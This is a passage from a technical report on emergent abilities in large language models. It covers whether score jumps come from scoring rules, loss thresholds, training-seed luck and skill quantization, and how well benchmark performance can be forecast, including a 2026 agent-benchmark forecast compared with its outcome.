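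| Task | Models | Training operations at which scores rose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 10²³ | 68 billion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | 3 to 5 × 10²³ | 70 to 280 billion |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | Gopher | 5 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
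| Word in Context (whether a word keeps its meaning) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

Some prompting and training techniques followed the same pattern. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only once training reached about 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved a model with 68 billion.

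A score that stays flat as models grow may still rise with more compute, as happened on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 did no better than chance at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much compute.

These models are now obsolete, and the sizes in the table turned out to reflect the training methods of the time. Wei and colleagues already knew of 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. Another team soon got an 11-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. Meta's LLaMA-13B later outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, thanks to more training text and better filtering. The shape of the curve still matters to forecasters, and researchers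 began to dispute that shape within a year.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. They supposed that a model's loss on each token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability given to the correct token, p = e^(−loss), then changes smoothly too. But many benchmarks use exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. For an answer of L tokens with independent errors,

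exact-match score ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of right tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The first model gets half the tokens right but scores almost zero. Raising its token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the score, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 49. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI makes the same point about addition, where exact match penalizes a sum with one wrong digit as heavily as a wildly wrong one.

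Errors on different tokens are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the formula reproduces the general shape of the published curves. It also makes the improvement in three-digit addition look much less dramatic. If each answer consists of three equally hard digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The second improvement is no faster than the first relative to the growth in model size.

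Multiple-choice grading can have a similar effect. A model gets full credit if it gives the correct option the highest probability, and no credit otherwise. On a two-option question, the score stays at zero as that probability rises from 0.10 to 0.49, then jumps to full credit when it reaches 0.51.

Short tests make gradual improvement even harder to see. A model with a true exact-match rate of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions. A score of zero out of 100 rules out only rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. If answers are ten tokens long, a model with a 3% rate already gets 70% of the tokens right.

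Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance on exact match.

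"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed signs of emergence, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-labeled list. That share depends partly on how many tasks used those two rules, so it does not prove that the rules caused the jumps. The paper tests this more directly by rescoring tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when these tasks were scored with the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

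"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" deliberately produced jumps in image models, for which nobody had reported any. Networks that compress and reconstruct small photographs improved smoothly when scored by squared error, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the score counted only images with an error below a chosen limit. Networks that classify handwritten characters also seemed to jump when they had to classify every image in a set correctly.

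Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved among small models whose scores were still flat. They replied that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which do not require long answers, and that a falling loss does not show at what model size the score will rise. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that the reported examples of emergent abilities were probably artifacts, but not that language models cannot have such abilities.

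Newer models show the scoring effect too. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, gave a panel of contemporary models problems whose answers had several fields. When every field had to be right, scores stayed near zero until a single system rose well above it, while scores with partial credit rose smoothly. They also calculated that if the failure rate on one field falls as scale^(−α), requiring k correct fields multiplies the necessary scale by about k^(1/α). With an α of 0.5, an answer with ten fields needs about 100 times the scale of an answer with one.

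### What "emergent" should mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a right-or-wrong score but rises steadily under a finer one.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that whether a property is emergent does not depend on how suddenly it appears. In the study of complex systems, they say, a property emerges when a simpler description captures the behavior of the whole, as the equations of fluid flow do without tracking every molecule. They would reserve the word for models that perform well because they have formed new, compressed internal representations. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that the abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple units and nobody can derive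 them from the behavior of single units. He therefore thinks that disputes over scoring do not bear on what makes them emergent.

Neither definition helps predict when a score will rise. Forecasters need the narrower definition that Schaeffer and colleagues took from the original paper, in which the change is sharp and where it will occur cannot be predicted from smaller models. By this definition, an ability can be emergent under one measure and predictable under another. Researchers have not settled how many abilities still count as emergent under the best measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the original claim and the objection side by side.

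### Jumps that remain under a smoother score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some jumps remain even with a continuous score, so scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, the three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

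Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily from the start. The other four benchmarks were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. On these, all three models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam benchmarks by the probability the models gave to the correct option. This measure has no cutoff, but it stayed flat until about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier because the models became less confident in wrong answers without getting better at finding the right one. On a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that until they reached the threshold. A smooth Brier curve, like the one Schaeffer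 and colleagues reported for LaMDA, is therefore weak evidence of smooth progress unless it improves beyond the score that an even spread would give.

On this basis, Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have:

score above chance = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold, and f rises as loss falls. If loss follows a power law with a floor, every loss threshold implies a minimum model size, which would explain the pattern Wei and colleagues saw.

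Turning a loss threshold into a forecast is difficult because loss falls slowly as compute increases. The illustrative curve from the previous section, which starts at a loss of 3.00 and has a floor of 1.8, reaches 2.2 after about 3.5 tenfold increases in compute and 2.1 after about 4.4. Here, an error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the compute needed by a factor of about eight.

The value of 2.2 also does not apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits it into tokens. It is unclear what the models learned at that point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions matters more, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

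### The luck of a training run

Training begins with random parameters and presents the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most scaling plots show a single run at each size, so readers cannot tell the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, depending on whether the network had learned a general method. As size increased, the share of successful runs and their average score both grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

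Suppose the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and a researcher trains one model at each size. In about 71% of such series, the smaller models all fail and the larger ones all succeed, so the plot shows a single jump. The jump comes after the first size in 15% of all series, after the second in 34% and after the third in 23%, so two researchers could easily report different thresholds for the same ability.

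Scoring did not cause these clusters. The results still split in two when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, which is a continuous quantity. They did find a real size threshold, since no network succeeded until it had at least three layers or two attention heads (the parts that select which earlier tokens to use). Some runs succeeded at this minimum size, but most succeeded only in networks well above it, so a plot with one run per size would usually place the threshold too high.

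Repeating the experiment with full language models would have cost too much. Instead, the team took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, randomly reset their last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the mix, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. The lower group had failed to learn the answer format, so the experiment is better evidence about how models learn formats than about how they gain knowledge. The models' loss on the MMLU questions also split into clusters, but their overall training loss formed a single smooth hump, which would not have revealed the split.

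Training does not always produce the right skill. Zhao and colleagues trained six-layer networks to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. Most networks applied the correct rule every time, but some consistently applied the cruder one.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the finding to Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task required. These models are still tiny compared with leading ones. For any one task, luck matters less as models grow and nearly every run succeeds. In leading models, it therefore probably matters most for abilities those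 models can only just learn.

### Grokking and other abrupt changes in training

Networks can also change abruptly during a single training run, without any change in size. The best-known case is grokking, which Power and colleagues discovered in small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) recounts that the networks first memorized their training examples but still guessed at random on new ones. After many more passes through the data, they suddenly began to answer new examples perfectly. Their loss on the training data was near zero long before that, so it gave no sign of the change.

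Hong and Hong report that later work found the network gradually develops the mechanism for the general rule while test accuracy stays flat. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel modeled the jump as a phase transition, like water turning to steam. In their model, memorizing the examples and following the rule are competing states, and the second takes over at a critical point.

Grokking is an imperfect analogy for large language models. Du and colleagues note that these models usually do not train long enough to overfit their data as a whole. But the models might overfit the examples of a narrow pattern such as addition.

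Hong and Hong looked for a similar transition in ordinary text. Using five random seeds, they trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in a small collection of Shakespeare. Its loss fell smoothly, but over a short stretch of training, the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the variety of its misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. For example, "you" replaced the fragment "yo."

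They interpret this as a reorganization of the network rather than an artifact of scoring, because several continuous statistics changed at about the same time. The evidence is weaker than that interpretation requires. A string counts as a real word only if all its letters fit, so this measure is another form of exact match. The model also normally chose its most probable character, so a small shift in probability could change the output completely. Still, the experiment shows that behavior can change visibly without any sign of the change in the loss.

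### How many sudden skills can produce a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a theory of how a model's loss can fall smoothly while its skills appear suddenly. They were inspired partly by Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, form in a single abrupt step during training.

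The theory assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which Michaud and colleagues call quanta. A network either has a piece or lacks it, and it learns the most useful pieces first. The frequency with which the pieces are useful follows a power law, so the share of predictions that depend on the kth piece is

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose each prediction depends on one piece, and learning that piece lowers the loss on those predictions from b to a. A network with the first n pieces then has an average loss of approximately

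loss = a + c × n^(−α)

where c is a constant. This is a power law with a floor. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model, and the loss above the floor falls as size^(−α).

For example, let α be 1. The most common skill then matters for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. As a network learns more skills, its loss above the floor shrinks as follows:

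| Skills learned | Share of the original loss above the floor that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned removes about 90% of the remaining loss, so the loss curve is almost straight on logarithmic axes. Learning the 101st skill removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, too little to notice in the total. But on a benchmark that requires exactly that skill, the loss drops from b to a in one step.

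Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 puzzles to check that this can happen in a real network. To solve each one, a network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 bits was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The total loss fell roughly as a power law in model size, data and training time, but the networks learned each puzzle abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency.

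The evidence from language models is less clear. The researchers tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. This fits the theory if most predictions draw on many skills, though the researchers admit that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also tried to identify skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the model's parameters in training. The group sizes declined with an exponent of about −1.24. The predicted exponent was −1.08 and the uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it.

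*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The paper proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of steps, but does not claim that this model fully describes scaling.

Michaud and colleagues did only one run at each size, so they could not rule out that their sharp drops were noise. Zhao and colleagues later found that networks trained from different random seeds fell into clusters, which supports the idea that a network either has a skill or lacks it. But networks of the same size, trained on the same data, ended up with different skills, which complicates the assumption that networks learn skills in a fixed order.

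The theory also suggests that a benchmark score will jump if the task depends on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same scale. The score should climb gradually if the task depends on skills that models learn at widely different scales.

### Forecasting from a flat score

When scores are flat, a forecaster can first rescore the same answers with partial credit and add more questions. If a trend appears, the forecaster can extend it and convert the result back to the original score. The conversion matters because a half-correct answer is of little use to someone who needs a fully correct one, but it also magnifies errors. For a ten-token answer, token accuracies of 93% and 97% give exact-match scores of 48% and 74%.

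If repeated small training runs split into successes and failures, the forecast should state the probability of success and the likely score of a successful run. An average would be misleading because a 60% chance of scoring 80% and a 40% chance of scoring zero average to 48%, which no run would produce. Developers rarely train a leading model more than once, so the probability has to come from smaller models. Forecasts about the best model from any developer should also account for the number of attempts. If five developers each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. In practice, developers share methods and data, which makes their attempts less independent.

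If a finer score is also flat in every run, the forecaster should allow for a break like those in the broken power law and give a wide range. Any estimate of where the break will come must rely on evidence outside the fit, such as the loss at which models learned similar tasks, how often predicting the training text requires the skill, or how small models respond to extra training on the task.

If the quantization model is roughly right, an average over many different tasks is safer to extrapolate than a single benchmark, because one new skill barely changes the average. The average loses this advantage when many of the tasks depend on the same missing skill. A shared skill may be why scores on four of the benchmarks that Du and colleagues used began to rise at the same loss.

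## Predicting task performance before the ability appears

When a benchmark score is too flat to extrapolate, forecasters can first predict something that already has a trend, usually a model's loss or a general ability score, and then convert that prediction into a score on the task they care about. This two-step method works well for averages over many tasks and much less well for single tasks. It gives only short notice of an ability that no existing model has.

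### Two curves in a chain

The first curve is an ordinary scaling law or capability trend. The second relates loss to accuracy, and researchers often make it a sigmoid, the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L is the model's loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the best possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the model's score is halfway between those two scores, and k sets how steeply the score rises.

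Suppose loss follows the earlier illustrative curve, which falls from 3.00 toward a floor of 1.8, and the task is a four-option exam with b = 0.25, a = 0.75, L₀ = 2.2 and k = 10.

| Compute (multiple of the start) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.44 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 2.14 | 74% |

On the steep part of the sigmoid, small errors in predicted loss cause large errors in predicted accuracy. If the forecaster's predicted loss at 1,000 times the compute is off by 0.05, or about 2%, the predicted accuracy can range from 43% to 60%.

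A worse problem is that weak models provide almost no information about L₀. If L₀ were 2.0 instead of 2.2, the first two accuracies would be 25.0% and 25.1% instead of 25.0% and 25.7%, a difference too small to detect with 1,000 exam questions. But the accuracy at 1,000 times the compute would be 30% instead of 51%. The reliability of the second curve therefore depends on the models that already do better than guessing.

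### Accurate averages, inaccurate single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested a chain of this kind on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Many of the models were over-trained, meaning that they saw more text per parameter than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Developers often do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run. To allow for it, the researchers rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of training compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M:

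loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

For a fixed M, this is the familiar power law with a floor. Changing M shifts the curve up or down but leaves the exponent η alone. For the second step they used an exponential:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ are fitted constants. The curve resembles the lower half of a sigmoid. The exact-match formula from the discussion of scoring is a special case of it. When ε and k equal 1 and γ equals the length of the answer, the curve gives the chance of getting at least one token wrong.

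The team used five small training runs to predict the loss of two models that took about 300 times as much compute, and both predictions were within 0.7%. To predict task performance, they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters to the fit, which raised the compute needed from about 100 GPU-hours to 1,000. They then predicted the error rates of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate, for models trained on three collections of text.

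| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

Averaging helps because a task that improves faster than expected offsets one that improves more slowly. The 0.05% error was partly luck, however. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the error on the same prediction rose to 10.6%.

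The 17 tasks were chosen from a set of 46 by keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat guessing by ten percentage points. The result therefore concerns abilities that small models already had to some degree. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the first appearance of an ability.

### Using other developers' models

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models for every forecast. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models instead. These models come from many families, and a given amount of compute buys more ability in some families than in others, so a single plot of scores against compute would be a cloud. The researchers supposed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into general ability, and that ability determines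 scores in the same way for all of them. With a single dimension of ability, the model is

ability = u + v × log(C)

score = σ(w × ability + c)

where u and v belong to the family, w and c belong to the benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function used for the ECI. The ability estimates come from principal component analysis, a method that looks for the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences among models. The first such combination accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores, and Ruan and colleagues used the first three.

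On this scale, several abilities that others had called emergent rose along a smooth sigmoid, and the team could predict them from weaker models alone. The team also used the scores of GPT-4 and similar models on simpler benchmarks to predict how well they would do as agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Finally, the team predicted how much models would gain from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning as they became more capable.

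Predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent from its other benchmark scores is useful, but the forecaster needs access to GPT-4 or its scores first. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that a forecaster has to run a new model family through several benchmarks before applying the method to it. Extrapolating an existing family's scores to more compute avoids this, but it underestimates future scores because it leaves out the better algorithms of later families.

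### Fine-tuning as an early warning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to forecast performance on a task when every available model scores no better than guessing. The method is to fine-tune the models, that is, train them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat guessing at a higher loss than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves that threshold further toward weak models. Forecasters can measure how the threshold moves as the data shrink, then estimate where it would be with almost no data.

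The researchers described the score as flat up to a threshold and straight after it:

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0)

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the threshold loss. B is the score before a model reaches the threshold, A is the slope after it, and k, α and c describe how the threshold changes with D. Once all the parameters have been fitted together, setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

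Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with published copies saved during training. They fit it using only copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near guessing level on four benchmarks: MMLU, math word problems, common-sense questions, and judging whether sentences are grammatical. They measured the true thresholds with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their limit for success. That limit is generous, because an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, but some predictions were much closer.

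To see how early the ability could be predicted, the team removed the stronger copies from the fit until the predictions failed. On MMLU, the first model to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much compute as the models required for the prediction. The ratio was 3.9 for the math problems, but only 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's task performance from models with a thousandth of the compute, but those smaller models had already begun to improve on the tasks.

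Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that remains untested. All three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They used fine-tuned versions to estimate that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta trained larger models on the same data.

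Nobody knows yet why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model, or it may bring out an ability that was already there. The answer affects how far to trust the method for agents, whose tasks combine many skills that a small set of examples may not teach.

### How wrong answers spoil the forecast

Multiple-choice tests look like an easy case for prediction, since the model only has to prefer one of a few options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced why they are not. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they followed the calculation of a score one step at a time:

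1. The model gives the correct option a log-probability, measured against everything it could have written.
2. Taking the exponential turns this into an ordinary probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The model gets the point if that share is larger than any other option's.

For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions after step 1. Step 2 did not change the ranking of models. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 reduced that share further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation lost in step 3.

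Step 3 is the first to involve the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but wrong if it is all on one of them. Scaling up can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. In a made-up example, a small model gives the correct option 0.02 and its closest rival 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.10 and 0.12. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option five times the probability.

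In the real data, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as compute increased, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that averaging over questions doesn't remove the problem, because scores depend on which wrong option gains probability. They suggest fitting a scaling law to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether such laws would extrapolate. Gadre and colleagues predicted average performance accurately, but their averages covered many kinds of task and models trained with one recipe, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

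### Most tasks don't follow the simple curve

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how often task performance changes predictably with loss. It sorts all 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data by how performance changed as the loss fell.

| Behavior | What happens to the score |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a straight line once the loss has undergone a simple transformation |
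| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It improves along a sharp curve that is hard to extrapolate |

Only 18 tasks, or 39%, were predictable. The other 28 fell into the remaining five groups.

That share describes small models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and a task that looks trendless in them may improve in larger ones. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared trendless in another team's collection of models, whose losses covered a narrow range, but showed a trend across Gadre and colleagues' wider range. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in the other team's. The two teams used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. A forecaster can't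 assume that a curve from one laboratory will hold in another, even for the same benchmark.

The loss also depends on the validation text researchers choose. To compare models trained on different text, they measure loss on a common text that none of the models trained on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, measuring loss first on web text and then on code. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text. When it was measured on code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, which tests question answering within a conversation, changing the validation text reversed which training text looked better.

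This is probably because RedPajama includes code, while C4 is mostly English prose. Training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without improving its ordinary English as much, so its loss on code makes it look better at HellaSwag than it is. The validation text for a forecast should therefore resemble the task, and a conclusion that changes with the validation text deserves little confidence.

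### Learning the curve from past training runs

If no simple formula fits most tasks, a neural network could instead learn what typical curves look like. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 training runs with 66 tasks each. The language models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu forecasts a new run's accuracy from its accuracies so far, the amount of compute used between those measurements, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 individual words of validation text. Averaging these probabilities into a single loss would hide how they are distributed.

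In the tests, NeuNeu used the first 20% of a training run to predict task accuracies for the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted separately to each task. It also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid. Its 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of results. It still outperformed the sigmoid on 13 tasks it had not been trained on, on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on a model that is only partly a transformer, the standard design for language models.

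Each method had information that the other lacked. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. NeuNeu was given the new run's early results on each task, while the sigmoid relied on a relation learned from other runs. These early results matter a great deal, since a version of NeuNeu without loss information still achieved about 90% of the improvement.

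NeuNeu extrapolates a run to at most five times the compute already used, and it was tested only on tasks with a fixed set of answers. The results are good evidence that flexible predictors beat a fixed formula over that range. They do not show that such a predictor could predict an ability absent from every run it was trained on.

### A forecast for 2026 and its outcome

Pimpale and colleagues used two-step prediction to forecast how good the best available agents will be at a future date. They compared six methods. Two used a sigmoid to predict a benchmark score directly from either training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability with a straight line and then converted it to a benchmark score with a sigmoid. That measure was either the first principal component that Ruan and colleagues had used or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website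 where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

To test the methods, the team took 38 models and six benchmarks, sorted the models by release date, and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the best models of their time, where 0.1 is ten percentage points.

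| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The most accurate method predicted a principal component of benchmark scores from release date, but Pimpale and colleagues chose the second most accurate, which predicted Elo rating from release date. They did so because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate a principal component, and developers no longer published their models' training compute. The differences in accuracy between the methods are uncertain because few models in each group were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

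The team then made forecasts for three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects, and Cybench has tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, scored so that 0 is the starting program and 1 is the level of human experts. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model tools and manages its work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The team therefore made a low forecast from results with its own simple scaffold and a high forecast that added the best public results. For RE-Bench, the team had only the scores that METR had shared.

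Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecast overestimated the software score by six points and underestimated the hacking score by 16. On RE-Bench, the agents passed the human level about a year before the central estimate of December 2026, although their score of 1.13 comes from five of the seven tasks. The median predictions in a survey of 421 forecasters were 88% for software, 62% for hacking and 1.1 for RE-Bench. These were slightly less accurate than the high forecast on software and hacking, but much more accurate than the low forecast on RE-Bench.

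The low forecast, 54%, failed more clearly. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports results with a scaffold that offers only a command line, making it at least as simple as the one behind the forecast. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, solved 76.4% with it. By then, the scaffold mattered much less than the fitted curves implied. The gap between a simple scaffold and a good one was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and under five for Opus 4.5.

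The forecasts of when agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified show the same pattern. The central estimate for the best scaffolds was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from April, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, so that estimate was almost exactly right. The estimate for simple scaffolds was January 2028, but by September 2026 Vals AI had ten models above 90%, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97%, and had stopped testing new models because the benchmark no longer separated them.

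Pimpale and colleagues had warned of the main risk, which was that reasoning models, then very new, might make their forecasts too low. Nearly all the models in their fits came from the period when bigger pretraining runs drove progress.

### What a falling loss implies

Debates about scaling often mix two claims. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss keeps falling predictably as developers add compute and data. The strong scaling hypothesis is that useful abilities follow as the loss falls. Gadre and colleagues' loss predictions, accurate to within 1% at about 300 times the compute, support the weak claim over the range they tested. The strong claim also requires loss to reliably predict task performance, and most of the failures described above were failures of that prediction.

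Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this objection in their 2024 essay *AI Scaling Myths*. They argued that users care about what a model can do, while scaling laws only describe how well it predicts text. They accepted that larger models had so far brought new abilities, but they held that emergence follows no law and that no known regularity guaranteed the pattern would continue.

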